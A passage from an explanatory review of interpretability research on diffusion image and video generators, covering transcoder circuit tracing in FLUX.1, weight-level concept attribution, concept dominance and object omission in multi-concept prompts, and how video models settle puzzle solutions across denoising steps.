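Only z_i depends on the input, because the dot product is constant once training ends.

Suppose that a "red" feature has encoder (2, −1) and bias −0.4. An earlier "stop sign" feature has activation 2.0 and decoder (1, 0.5), so it contributes 2.0 × 1.5 = 3.0. A "white" feature with activation 1.5 and decoder (−0.5, 0.4) contributes 1.5 × (−1.4) = −2.1. The total is 3.0 − 2.1 − 0.4 = 0.5, which is above zero, so "red" is active. Without "stop sign" the total would be −2.5 and "red" would be inactive.

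Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind comparison on the language model Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) then used transcoders to draw whole graphs of how features influence one another in a language model, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did the same for models that also take images as input. With DifFRACT, Mazur and colleagues applied the method to diffusion transformers.

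### Turning one denoising step into a sum

Mazur and colleagues mainly studied FLUX.1 [schnell], running it in four steps at t ≈ 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They trained 32 transcoders, one for image tokens and one for text tokens in each of the first 16 double-stream blocks. Each has 49,152 features and adjusts its input for the noise level, as the SAE method TIDE does. In the two blocks they tested, this adjustment made almost no difference for image tokens. For text tokens, leaving it out doubled the error in one block and required several times as many active features in the other.

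The transcoders are imperfect substitutes. When all 32 replaced their MLPs, the finished latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. The composition usually survived, but textures and small objects changed. DifFRACT therefore keeps track of the errors when it explains a particular step:

1. Run the original model on the chosen prompt and store its internal values at the chosen step.
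2. Hold all attention weights at their stored values, so that each attention layer computes a fixed weighted sum.
3. Hold the number by which each normalisation layer divides at its stored value.
4. Replace each MLP with its transcoder plus the error that the transcoder made on this input.
5. Choose a target feature and work backwards to find how strongly it depends on each earlier token vector.

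Apart from rounding, the frozen copy gives the same output as the original model on this input. With the set of active features also held constant, the target's value h before its ReLU is a sum:

h = constant + earlier features + transcoder errors + input embeddings

An earlier feature with activation z and decoder d contributes

z · (g ⊙ gate) · d

Here g is how much h changes per unit change in the token vector after that feature's block, gate is the block's modulation gate, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Since g depends on the stored attention weights, the connection between two features holds only for this prompt and step, unlike the constant dot product in the simpler case.

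Each earlier feature has causes of its own, so DifFRACT repeats the calculation for the most influential ones, up to 1,000 times per graph. This takes about 40 minutes on one Nvidia H100. DifFRACT then merges copies of the same feature at different positions and prunes the graph. It keeps the most influential text features that together account for 80% of the text features' influence on the target, and does the same for image features. It then keeps the connections that account for 98% of the remaining influence. For image-token targets, this reduces the median number of nodes from 10,356 to 310. The pruned graph still has about 16,000 connections, so a person can read only part of it.

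The sum is exact before DifFRACT drops any small contributions. In the pruned graphs for image-token targets, the remaining contributions differed from the sum by a median of 11%. The sum is also exact only for the frozen copy, in which attention can't react to a change. To test the graphs on the original model, Mazur and colleagues removed one feature at a time and measured the change in others. The graphs' predictions and the measured changes had a median rank correlation of 0.69 for image-token targets and 0.56 for text-token targets. The graphs are therefore a useful guide to which features matter most, but individual connections still need testing.

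### From text-driven to image-driven computation

Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image-token features at each of the four steps, giving 80 graphs. In each graph, they measured the share of attribution that came from text tokens, using the absolute value of each contribution. They then repeated the analysis on FLUX.1 [dev] and SD3.5 Medium at matching noise levels.

| Time t | FLUX.1 [schnell] | FLUX.1 [dev] | SD3.5 Medium |
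|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| About 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| About 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| About 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

In both FLUX models, most of the shift happens between t = 1 and t = 0.75. The shift is slower and less complete in SD3.5 Medium, where the text embeddings still directly supply 17% of all attribution at t ≈ 0.25, compared with about 1% in the FLUX models. The step schedule does not explain this difference, because the models are compared at equal noise levels. But they also differ in guidance and in how much of each model was traced. The 16 traced blocks make up two thirds of SD3.5 Medium but less than a third of FLUX.1.

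A low text share late in the run shows that the model takes little new information from the prompt at that point. The prompt can still affect the result through the noisy latent, which each graph treats as given. By t = 0.25, that latent already contains whatever the prompt contributed at earlier steps. At t = 1 the latent is pure noise, so we expect a high text share.

Given this shift, changing text features should work only in the early steps. Mazur and colleagues tested this on FLUX.1 [schnell] with 12 cat prompts and three seeds each. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat in 72.2% of images (26 of 36) when done during the first two steps, and in none when done during the last two.

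Late prompt switches may have failed because too little denoising remained. That matters less here, because each pair of steps covers half of the denoising time, so the late failure is better evidence that the cat was already established in the latent by t = 0.5.

"Suppression" in these experiments is much stronger than removal. Multiplying a feature's activation by 0 would remove it, but the cat experiment multiplied it by −30, so a feature that normally adds 2d to the MLP's output adds −60d instead. Strikingly, the cat survives even this strong intervention when it is applied late. The early result is weaker evidence that the model normally depends on these features to draw a cat, because such a large change could also erase the cat in other ways.

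In a single example, suppressing "watercolor" features in the first two steps removed the style, while suppressing them in the last two did not visibly change the picture. This fits the finding from SD 1.4 that style is easiest to change in the middle of a run, since the first two of the four steps extend down to t = 0.5.

### Why a white stop sign comes out red

Image generators often ignore a requested colour when the object almost always has a different one. For the prompt "a white stop sign", Mazur and colleagues traced a feature in FLUX.1 [schnell] that is active on red regions of any object. The positive contributions from text features that associate "stop sign" with red were larger than the negative contributions from features for "white", so the red feature stayed active, as in the worked example above.

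Suppressing only the red feature gave the requested colour in fewer than half of the 30 seeds. When Mazur and colleagues also suppressed three of the associated text features from the graph, 26 to 30 seeds gave the requested colour for each of three prompts: the white stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate.

Changing four features might simply be more effective than changing one. To check this, Mazur and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the three companions, using eight prompts and 30 seeds each, with blind labelling. One method used the features most active on the prompt. Another used those whose activity differed most from their activity on a neutral prompt. The co-activation method used features that tended to be active with the red feature across 48 prompts.

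| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Plus three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Plus three by contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Plus three by co-activation | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

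The difference between 82.1% and 76.7% is not statistically significant, so the graph was not clearly better than co-activation at producing the right colour. Its advantage was destroying fewer objects, but when a vision-language model labelled the same images, it found a gap of only 2.5 points, also not significant.

Most of the graph's failures came from one prompt. It destroyed the object in all 30 images of blue strawberries, but in only about three of the other 210 images. Red may be so central to how the model represents a strawberry that suppressing the association removes the fruit. The comparison slightly favours the graph, because the same four features had already succeeded on three of the eight prompts.

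The evidence is stronger for the other two models. Among images that were red without intervention, the graph's choice gave the requested colour in 81.9% for FLUX.1 [dev], compared with 62.7% for co-activation, and destroyed 7.2% of objects instead of 31.3%. For SD3.5 Medium, it gave the requested colour in 65.7% instead of 41.4%, but still destroyed a third of the objects, compared with 57.6% for co-activation. All of these percentages are based on labels from a vision-language model.

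### Suppressors and features outside the concept's own words

A graph can also show features that reduce the activity of others. In the graph of a cat feature in FLUX.1 [schnell], Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that was most active on the word "dog" and had many negative connections. They suspected that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. They tested this on 36 images from dog prompts, multiplying the activations by the numbers in the table.

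| Dog features | Suppressor | Images with a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by −60 | Unchanged | 1 of 36 |
| Unchanged | Multiplied by −60 | 0 of 36 |
| Multiplied by −20 | Multiplied by −30 | 13 of 36 |

The combination worked far better than either change alone, as we would expect if the model both represents the dog and suppresses the cat. However, the experiment lacks a condition with the dog features at −20 and the suppressor unchanged. That change alone might sometimes produce a cat, whereas a push of −60 may damage the picture too much for any animal to replace the dog.

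Some influential features are active only on words other than the concept's own. For a baseball bat, the graph included text features for "batter" and "glove". Suppressing these usually left a plain wooden stick, while suppressing the features for the bat itself more often replaced or removed the object. Human raters saw a stick-like result in 87.5% of images when the "batter" and "glove" features were suppressed, and in 27.1% when the bat features were. With a vision-language model as the rater, the first figure was only 37.5%, so the measured effect depends on who or what does the rating.

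In the graph for a reflection feature in block 12 (counting from 0), the main source was a similar feature in block 11. Suppressing the block 12 feature often deformed the water or mirror as well as weakening the reflection. Among the images where the reflection weakened or disappeared, the surface stayed intact in 38 of 44 when the block 11 feature was suppressed, compared with 18 of 48 for the block 12 feature. Suppressing two other block 11 features that ranked far lower in the graph changed none of 85 images, so the effect depends on which feature in that block is suppressed.

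The method has also revealed information that the model represents in its text tokens but barely uses when generating the image. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", a text feature for emptiness was active on the word "without", yet FLUX.1 [schnell] usually drew the cat. Strongly amplifying the emptiness features raised the share of images without a cat from 8.75% to only 12.5%, while suppressing the "cat" features removed the cat from all 80 images.

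### What the graphs leave out

A graph explains one feature at one position and one step, not a whole image. If a feature at t = 0.5 depends on the noisy latent, the graph ends at the latent and cannot show which features at t = 0.75 produced that part of it. Following a concept through a run therefore requires comparing graphs from different steps.

Even within a step, much of the computation can't be traced to an identified cause. For image-token targets, earlier features account for 46% of the quantity being explained, and error terms account for 30%. These errors include both what the transcoders failed to reconstruct and features that the search didn't follow because it had reached its limit. Input embeddings account for another 12%, and thresholds and pruning remove the rest. For text-token targets, features account for 84%.

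Because the attention weights are frozen, the graphs show what passes from the word "fox" to an image token but not why the token attends to that word. They also omit the last three double-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks of FLUX.1. The interventions still pass through those blocks, so the final image reflects computation outside the graphs. In SD3.5 Medium, the graphs cover only the prompted pass of classifier-free guidance.

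Mazur and colleagues found their case studies through an exploratory search, in which they inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis. They report that they did not choose cases by whether the intervention later worked. Even so, the cases show what the method can find in favourable examples and do not measure how often a randomly chosen feature would have an understandable graph.

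The features themselves are another reason for caution. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 transcoders for language models and found that many features nearly copy a single MLP neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's and the MLP's responses to small input changes had an overall similarity of about 0.3. The neuron-like features alone reached that figure, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05 and were less likely to reappear when training started from a different random seed.

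If the same holds for FLUX.1, some nodes in a DifFRACT graph may depend on the transcoder's random seed more than on the model. In the ablation tests on the original model, changing one feature's direction affected others roughly as predicted, which reduces this worry. Retraining the transcoders with a new seed and tracing the stop sign again would be a more direct check.

### Scoring individual weights

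A simpler approach is to score parts of the network by whether they help or hinder a concept, without tracing a route between them. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, did this for individual weights. If J measures how strongly the model generates a concept, the score of a weight w is

score = w · ∂J/∂w

Multiplying a weight w by the gradient of J with respect to w estimates how much J would fall if w became 0. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, so removing it should slightly weaken the concept. A negative score means removing the weight should strengthen the concept. One forward and one backward pass give the scores for all weights, without a transcoder.

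Nguyen and colleagues tested the scores mainly on SD 1.4, a U-Net. For each of ten objects, they removed the highest-scoring 0.1% of weights in the feed-forward (MLP) layers. An image classifier then recognised the object in 1.8% of images on average, down from 78.2%, while its accuracy on the other objects fell only to 71.2%. Removing weights from cross-attention worked much worse, with accuracy at 25.4% on the target object and 42.3% on the others. These results give some support to DifFRACT's focus on MLPs, although they come from a different architecture.

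Removing weights with negative scores instead raised the share of images with recognisable cassette players from 7.2% to 27.6%, and with recognisable chain saws from 69.0% to 98.2%. SD 1.4 therefore contains weights that suppress a concept, much like the suppressor feature in FLUX.1 [schnell]. There is less evidence for transformers. On SD3.5, Nguyen and colleagues report only on removing nudity, which reduced detections on one set of prompts from 514 to 157.

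The scores rely on a linear approximation, which matched the measured change in J well when Nguyen and colleagues removed random sets of weights from SD 1.4. Each score covers many seeds and noise levels, so it describes a concept more generally than a graph for one prompt does. But it does not show what a weight responds to, which other parts of the model it acts through, or when in the run it matters. Calculating J separately at each noise level could show when a weight matters, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest analysing specific stages of denoising as future work.

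## Competition between concepts in one prompt

When FLUX.1 draws a red stop sign for a prompt that asks for a white one, a learned association overrides the prompt. Two requested concepts can also compete with each other. Given "a fox and a badger on a blue sofa", a model may draw only the fox (omission), draw one animal with a fox's coat and a badger's striped face (blending), or draw everything but make the fox blue and the sofa orange (attributes attached to the wrong objects). Only omission clearly counts as dominance. Blending is a partial case, and swapped colours leave every requested object in the picture.

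Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, counted how often some of these outcomes occur. They ran an object detector on the finished images and recorded a blend when the boxes for the two objects overlapped by more than 90%. The detector agreed with human labels 81% of the time. The animal column covers 400 prompts, and the other two cover 1,000 prompts about coloured objects.

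| Outcome | SD 1.4, two animals | SD 1.4, coloured objects | SD3, coloured objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects | 12.3% | 25.4% | 68.4% |
| A blend, alone or beside one object | 20.3% | 6.8% | 7.1% |
| Only the first-named object | 46.0% | 43.8% | 15.3% |
| Only the second-named object | 20.0% | 19.5% | 7.4% |
| Neither | 1.5% | 4.5% | 1.8% |

SD3, the only diffusion transformer in the table, omits objects far less often than SD 1.4. But when SD3 generates only one of the objects in a prompt, that object is still about twice as likely to be the one named first.

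Omission also gets worse when a prompt names more objects or similar ones. Baek and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.82 for SD3.5 Medium with two objects and 0.24 with six, close to their figures for FLUX.1 [dev]. *Enhancing MMDiT-Based Text-to-Image Models for Similar Subject Generation* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that SD3's success rate can fall below 20% when a prompt names several similar subjects, such as a duck and a goose.

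### DominanceBench and its score

In *Dominant vs. Dominated*, Jeong and Lee (2025) studied prompts for which the same concept dominates the image with almost every seed. For example, "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" keeps producing the Bavarian castle and hardly ever a coaster.

Their benchmark, DominanceBench, contains 300 such prompts. Jeong and Lee took captions from LAION, the collection of captioned images that Stable Diffusion trained on, and kept those that pair an artist, landmark or character with an everyday object. They generated ten images per caption with SD 1.4. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, then answered five yes-or-no questions about each concept in each image. If C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of "yes" answers for the expected winner and the other concept, the image's score is

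score = 100 · C₁(5 − C₂) / 25

A caption entered the benchmark if at least seven of its ten images scored above 36. That threshold is the upper quartile of scores for 300 comparison prompts that usually produce both concepts.

Suppose a model draws "a fox and a badger" with 50 seeds, and the five answers about each animal always agree. The table shows how the score is calculated in both directions.

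| Outcome | Images | Score, fox over badger | Score, badger over fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both animals | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the fox | 27 | 100 | 0 |
| Only the badger | 8 | 0 | 100 |
| Neither | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over 50 images | | 54 | 16 |

With unanimous answers, the average score is the percentage of images that show only the fox. It would still be 54 if the other 23 images showed neither animal, so the four counts are more informative than the score alone. Mixed answers can also make the score misleading. An image with five "yes" answers for the fox and three for the badger scores 40, which is above the threshold even though most answers indicate that the badger is present. Such borderline images matter little in DominanceBench, because 266 of the 300 prompts would still qualify with a threshold of 60.

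For other models, Jeong and Lee averaged the score over ten images per prompt. The average exceeded the threshold for 70% of the prompts in SD 2.1, 85% in SDXL and 67% in PixArt-α, the only diffusion transformer they tested. This is an easier test than the entry rule, since four fully dominated images out of ten give an average of 40. On 300 prompts not filtered with SD 1.4, the rates were 93% for SD 1.4 and 51% for SD 2.1. For 85% of the DominanceBench images they checked, people agreed with Qwen2.5-VL about which concepts were present.

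### Uniform training images

Jeong and Lee propose that a model learns a rigid picture of a concept when the training images of that concept are similar, and that this rigid picture displaces more flexible ones. Photographs of Neuschwanstein, for example, look much alike, while coasters vary in shape, colour and material.

To test this, they taught SD 1.4 and SD 2.1 new concepts called "sks castle", "sks mountain" and "sks arena", using photographs of Neuschwanstein, Machu Picchu and the Colosseum. "Sks" is a string with no useful prior meaning. For each concept they built five sets of 120 images, ranging from nearly identical to fairly varied, and trained a separate copy of the U-Net on each set without changing the text encoder. They then paired each new concept with others, such as a fountain, in 100 prompts with ten seeds each. The new concept came first in half of the prompts and second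 in the rest.

More uniform images led to higher dominance scores. The mountain's average score fell by 29.9 points in SD 1.4 and 7.3 points in SD 2.1 between the most uniform set and the most varied. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of concept and model, the exception being the arena in SD 2.1. A cartoon character and a painter's style showed the same pattern.

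This is good evidence that training images can cause dominance, at least during fine-tuning. It is less clear that the concept's uniformity is responsible, because a set of near-identical castle photographs also contains few other objects, and the model may have learned that nothing else belongs in a picture of that castle. Fine-tuning on varied photographs of the castle that never include a second object would separate the two explanations.

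The explanation also fits some DominanceBench categories better than others. Jeong and Lee measured how much LAION images of each concept differ, using the distance between their CLIP vectors. The median was 0.31 for landmarks, 0.44 for characters, 0.466 for artists and 0.467 for everyday objects. By this measure, images linked to painters such as Van Gogh are about as varied as images of everyday objects such as mugs, so uniformity does not explain why a painter's style would suppress the mug. However, CLIP distance may miss similarities in brushwork.

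### Attention in the first steps

Jeong and Lee next looked at cross-attention in the two older U-Nets. At the first of 50 steps, attention in the low-resolution layers was more concentrated on a single word for DominanceBench prompts than for the comparison prompts. In three of those layers, the most attended word belonged to the dominant concept in 253 of 300 prompts for SD 1.4, but only 162 for SD 2.1.

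Over the first ten steps (down to t ≈ 0.84), attention to the losing concept fell, while attention to the winner held steady or rose at first. For a prompt about a Colosseum pouch, "pouch" initially received strong attention in the middle of the network, but then lost most of its attention area. Jeong and Lee tracked the winner in layers 8 to 10 and the loser in layer 7, where attention to each word peaked, so the two trends are not strictly comparable.

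A small intervention suggests that attention strength explains only part of the problem. In the early steps of SD 1.4, strengthening attention to the losing concept lowered the average dominance score from 80.1 to 77.3, weakening attention to the winning concept lowered it to 78.7, and doing both lowered it to 74.8. We would expect a larger drop if the early imbalance in attention were the main cause, although stronger rescaling might have lowered the score further.

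Jeong and Lee also disabled individual attention heads by shrinking their scores almost to zero before the softmax. A head treated this way still passes on information but weights all words nearly equally. They counted a prompt as repaired if disabling any one head changed the image substantially and brought its score below 36. For comparison, they used prompts that make a model reproduce a memorized training image.

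| Prompts | Model | Repaired by disabling one head |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized images | SD 1.4 | 388 of 500 (77.6%) |
| DominanceBench | SD 1.4 | 136 of 300 (45.3%) |
| DominanceBench | SD 2.1 | 36 of 300 (12.0%) |

Disabling random pairs or triplets of heads rarely repaired more. In SD 1.4 it mostly damaged the image, and in SD 2.1 the same concept stayed dominant in most images. Jeong and Lee conclude that dominance depends on many heads at once. Even the 45.3% may be too high, because every head gave a prompt another chance to succeed, and a large change to the image can restore a missing object by chance, as a new seed can.

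### Word order and the text encoder

In an earlier paper, *Multi-Concept T2I-Zero*, Tunanyan, Xu and colleagues (2023) placed the cause of this competition before denoising starts. They argued that the first-named concept often dominates in Stable Diffusion and that its text vector tends to be longer.

The length of a word's text vector affects its influence on the image because cross-attention computes both the key and the value from that vector. Suppose two words match an image token equally well, but one vector is 20% longer, so that their attention scores are 3.6 and 3.0. The softmax gives the word with the longer vector e^0.6 ≈ 1.8 times the weight. Its value vector is also 20% longer, so it contributes about 2.2 times as much.

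Tunanyan and colleagues found that swapping "cat" and "dog" before the text encoder changed which animal dominated, while swapping the encoder's output vectors did not. They took this to show that the encoder had already determined which animal would dominate. But swapping the output vectors could hardly have changed the result, because Stable Diffusion's cross-attention adds up contributions from all the text vectors and ignores their order, so the U-Net received the same information either way. The informative result is that word order at the encoder's input matters. Their evidence consists mostly of example pictures, including some in which shortening the dominant vector brought back the other animal.

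Later work strongly supports the part about order. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the animal names in their 400 prompts, the preference reversed too. The animal now named first appeared alone in 47.0% of images, compared with 21.8% for the other. They attribute this to the causal mask in CLIP's text encoder, which lets each word take in information only from earlier words. In "a cat and a dog", the vector for "dog" therefore contains some information about the cat, but not vice versa.

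The causal mask may not fully explain the preference for early words. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) placed filler sentences in front of captions and found that every CLIP-type encoder it tested then retrieved the matching images less accurately, including SigLIP, whose text encoder has no causal mask. This supports a general preference for early words, but the experiment tested image search and doesn't show what happens during generation.

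Correcting the text vectors does not necessarily make the missing object appear. Chen and colleagues replaced the second animal's vector with one encoded from a prompt about that animal alone. The ratio of images with only the first animal to images with only the second fell from 2.30 to 1.45, but the share with both animals also fell, from 12.3% to 7.0%. A gentler correction, which optimizes the vectors to be more distinct, lowered the ratio from 2.65 to 1.39 on another run of SD 1.4 but raised the share with both animals by only half a percentage point. In that model, the text vectors seem to influence which animal is missing more than whether one is missing. The gentler correction had a larger effect in SD3, where it raised the share with both objects from 68.4% to 76.3%.

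None of these experiments tests vector length, so that part of the 2023 account still rests on Tunanyan and colleagues' examples.

The word-order and training-image explanations can both be true. Jeong and Lee kept the text encoder fixed and used both word orders, so order cannot explain the effect of uniform training images. Differences in training images cannot explain the effect of order either, because Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the same animals. In DominanceBench, the two causes may reinforce each other, because captions such as "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" name the more uniform concept first. Two thirds of the benchmark's prompts still exceed the threshold in PixArt-α, even though it encodes prompts with T5, which has no causal mask.

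Word order can also affect where objects appear in the image. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) swapped two names in the prompt partway through denoising and concluded that the layout forms separately from the step that assigns an identity to each position. Its remedy is to start with a prompt that gives no order and switch to the full prompt once the layout has formed.

### Separating concepts before denoising

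Marioriyad, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem*, compared three possible signs of object omission in the attention maps of Stable Diffusion models: weak attention, scattered attention, and overlap between the maps of different objects. Overlap was the most important. They reduce this overlap by repeatedly adjusting the latent during denoising.

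Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rectify Then Diffuse*, make a single adjustment before denoising begins. They run the U-Net once on the starting noise, extract a 32×32 attention map for each concept, and rescale each map to run from 0 to 1. For maps M₁ and M₂, the overlap is

O = Σ M₁M₂ / (Σ M₁ + Σ M₂ − Σ M₁M₂)

where the sums run over all positions. With three positions, maps of (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5) overlap by 1/(1.5 + 1.5 − 1) = 0.5. If the second map were (0, 0.5, 1), the overlap would be only 0.09. The method computes the direction g in which changing the noise x would reduce the overlap fastest, and takes one step:

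x′ = x + 0.02 · ‖x‖ · g/‖g‖

The new noise differs from the old by 2% of its length, so a typical number in the latent changes by about 0.02 standard deviations. The model then denoises it as usual, with the same prompt, weights and sampler.

Zhu and colleagues show decoded states and attention maps at steps 5, 10, 25 and 49 of 50, which correspond to t of about 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. At steps 5 and 10 the decoded states are still mostly noise, but the attention maps already occupy particular areas. By step 25 those areas have started to turn into recognisable objects, and at step 49 the picture is almost finished. With the correction, the maps for a lion and a horse are compact and separate from early on. In the CO3 examples, which use an earlier method that corrects the run repeatedly, the maps stay in the same region and one concept gradually takes over. These are selected examples, but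 the average overlap at step 5 is also lower with the new method (0.211) than with CO3 (0.240) or unmodified SDXL (0.292).

The table gives scores on a benchmark of 276 prompts. The scores come from BLIP-VQA, a model that answers questions about whether the requested content is in the image.

| Model | Method | Two animals | Animal and object | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Unmodified | 0.695 | 0.865 | 0.493 |
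| SDXL | CO3 | 0.744 | 0.888 | 0.515 |
| SDXL | Rectify Then Diffuse | 0.808 | 0.842 | 0.750 |
| SD 2.1 | Unmodified | 0.694 | 0.800 | 0.624 |
| SD 2.1 | CO3 | 0.708 | 0.755 | 0.532 |
| SD 2.1 | Rectify Then Diffuse | 0.719 | 0.795 | 0.618 |

The correction greatly improved results for two objects in SDXL but not in SD 2.1, and it slightly worsened results for pairs of an animal and an object in both models. On 1,000 more complex prompts, human raters gave SDXL's images 0.66 out of 1 with the correction, compared with 0.47 without it and 0.63 with CO3. The correction added 0.31 seconds to a run of 4.89 seconds. It often failed when one concept had to shape another. For example, a prompt for an ax-shaped bed could produce a separate ax.

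### An early cause or an early remedy

A successful early correction does not prove that the fault starts early. With a deterministic sampler, a suitable change to the starting noise could repair a fault that arises at any step. A new seed can also restore a badger that was missing from the image.

The result is more informative than finding a lucky seed because Zhu and colleagues chose the direction of the change by its effect on overlap. But their ablations do not include a random change of the same size, which would show how much the direction matters. A stricter test would start with seeds that produce both animals, make an equally small change that increases the overlap, and count how often one animal disappears.

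The comparison of methods gives only mixed support for overlap as the cause of omission. ToMe, a method that merges related words, has more overlap at step 5 than CO3 (0.265 against 0.240) but scores much higher on pairs of objects (0.644 against 0.515). An early correction seems to be enough for many prompts in SDXL, and overlap probably contributes to omission without fully explaining it.

Evidence from transformers also points to the early steps. Baek and colleagues varied how long they shifted the keys of object words in FLUX.1 [dev]. Shifting them for only the first five of 30 steps, down to t = 0.95, raised accuracy on two objects from 0.82 to 0.88, more than half of the gain from fifteen steps. Continuing from fifteen steps to the end added nothing. But every version started at the first step, so the experiment does not show whether a later start would have worked as well.

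Zhu and colleagues did not test a diffusion transformer. In SD3, Wei and colleagues found that the maps for a duck and a goose overlapped at step 5 of 28. For a cat and a dog, the maps from the CLIP and T5 encodings of the prompt gave different locations for each animal, which cannot happen in models with a single text encoder. In FLUX.2, maps of prompt words would also leave out the template tokens that Li and colleagues identified.

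Zhu and colleagues did not test on DominanceBench either, where separating the concepts could be the wrong goal. A good picture of a Neuschwanstein Castle coaster has the castle printed on the coaster, so the two concepts need to occupy the same place.

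## Intermediate states in video generation

A motion is harder to locate in a model than an object because it exists only across frames. Unlike images, video also raises the question of whether a model computes a result from frame to frame or over the denoising steps, each of which updates all the frames together.

Researchers study intermediate states in video generation with visual puzzles. For example, a model receives a picture of a maze and a prompt that tells an elf to walk to a gift, and it generates a clip of the walk. An early explanation for why this sometimes works was "chain of frames", the idea that the model solves the puzzle frame by frame, much as a language model writes out its reasoning. Two papers from 2026 examined the denoising steps instead and reached different conclusions. Wang and colleagues argue that the model considers several solutions and discards the bad ones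 over many steps, while Newman and colleagues argue that it settles on a route almost immediately.

### Several candidates in one prediction

Wang and colleagues mainly studied VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan2.2 fine-tuned on a large collection of visual puzzles. They decoded its predictions of the clean video at successive denoising steps. In one maze, faint robots took both the upper and lower routes, then the one on the lower route grew stronger and the other faded. In another task, a plant that had to move onto a shelf moved toward four levels at once, and in a third, a rotating shape appeared at many overlaid angles. They inspected 200 examples by eye and found several candidate solutions in 72% of them. Most of the others were simpler tasks in which the prediction went straight to a solution.

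They call this process "chain of steps" and compare it to a search that prunes wrong branches. They also describe runs in which later predictions corrected earlier ones. In one, the first prediction showed a rotated stack with the wrong number of cubes in the wrong places, and later predictions fixed the number and the positions.

### Noise at one step and noise in one frame

Wang and colleagues overwrote parts of the latent with random noise to test whether the steps matter more than the frames. In one condition they replaced every frame at a single step, and in the other a single frame at every step. The undisturbed model scored 0.685 on VBVR-Bench, a puzzle benchmark on which people score 0.974. Noise at one step cut the score to below 0.3, while noise in one frame lowered it much less.

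These two disturbances differ greatly in size. The model's clips average about 100 frames, or roughly 26 latent frames, so replacing one latent frame leaves about 96% of the latent intact. Wang and colleagues point out that the network can rebuild the missing frame from its neighbours. Replacing all the frames leaves only the prompt, the input picture and the time. We would expect the score to collapse whether the model was still choosing between candidates or had settled on an answer long before and was only preserving it.

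The effect of the noise also depends on the step at which it is introduced. At the first step the latent is already pure noise, so replacing it only changes the seed. At later steps the noise destroys more signal and leaves fewer steps to rebuild it, and the network receives pure noise where its training inputs always contained some signal. These effects alone should make a run increasingly sensitive until the end. Wang and colleagues instead found that sensitivity, measured by comparing the network's representations with and without the noise, peaked around steps 20 to 30 of 50 and then fell. The fall is some evidence for a critical period. A fairer test of steps against frames would replace the same share of the latent at the same step, either scattered over all the frames or concentrated in one.

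Two of their other results weaken the contrast. Cutting the clip to 17 frames lowered the score to 0.663, and a single-frame version of the task scored only 0.581, so the frames do help, perhaps as storage. A version distilled from 50 steps to four still scored 0.605. If the model needed many steps to compare its candidates, we might expect a larger loss. Some of the loss may also come from the puzzle fine-tuning, which was applied at half strength in the distilled version.

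### Layer swaps and averaged seeds

Wang and colleagues traced the choice of object within a single denoising step to the middle of the network. They placed two objects on a blank background, ran the first denoising step in two configurations, and copied the representation at one layer from one run into the other. Swapping the representation at a single layer between about 15 and 35, out of 40, could reverse which object was selected. Across ten pairs, such as a cat and a bicycle, with five seeds each, the share of reversals rose towards the middle layers and fell towards the last. The early layers may matter more than this curve suggests, because the prompt is fed into every block of Wan2.2, so later blocks may restore the original target after an early swap.

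They then tried to exploit the middle layers by averaging the activations of layers 20 to 29 across three runs with different seeds, at the first step only. This raised the score on VBVR-Bench from 0.685 to 0.716. Averaging layers 0 to 9 gave 0.688, and averaging all layers gave 0.690.

| Seeds averaged | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.685 |
| 2 | 0.688 |
| 3 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 0.729 |
| 5 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 0.675 |

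Wang and colleagues see the gain as support for their account, because averaging could preserve a richer set of candidates. But averaging also removes features specific to each seed. If typical early states lead to better answers than unusual ones, this could raise scores even if the model never compared candidates. Chance may also affect these scores, since the drop between five and six seeds is larger than the gain from averaging three.

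### A route that is visible by step 5

Newman and colleagues used Wan2.2 without puzzle fine-tuning. Most of their mazes came from Frozen Lake, in which an elf must reach a gift without entering any lake cell. To compare an early prediction with the finished clip, they counted how many pixels in each maze cell differed from the background, added up over all frames. If m_t lists these counts for the prediction at time t and m_0 lists them for the finished clip, the similarity is

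C = (m_t · m_0) / (‖m_t‖ ‖m_0‖)

On 163 mazes of 4×4 cells, the average similarity was 93% at step 5 of 40 and close to 100% by step 10. Both steps are at high noise levels because Wan2.2 ran with a schedule shift of 5, which replaces t with 5t/(1 + 4t) and so puts step 5 at t ≈ 0.97 and step 10 at t ≈ 0.94. In a version of HunyuanVideo-1.5 distilled to eight steps, the similarity levelled off in the first 10% to 15% of the schedule.

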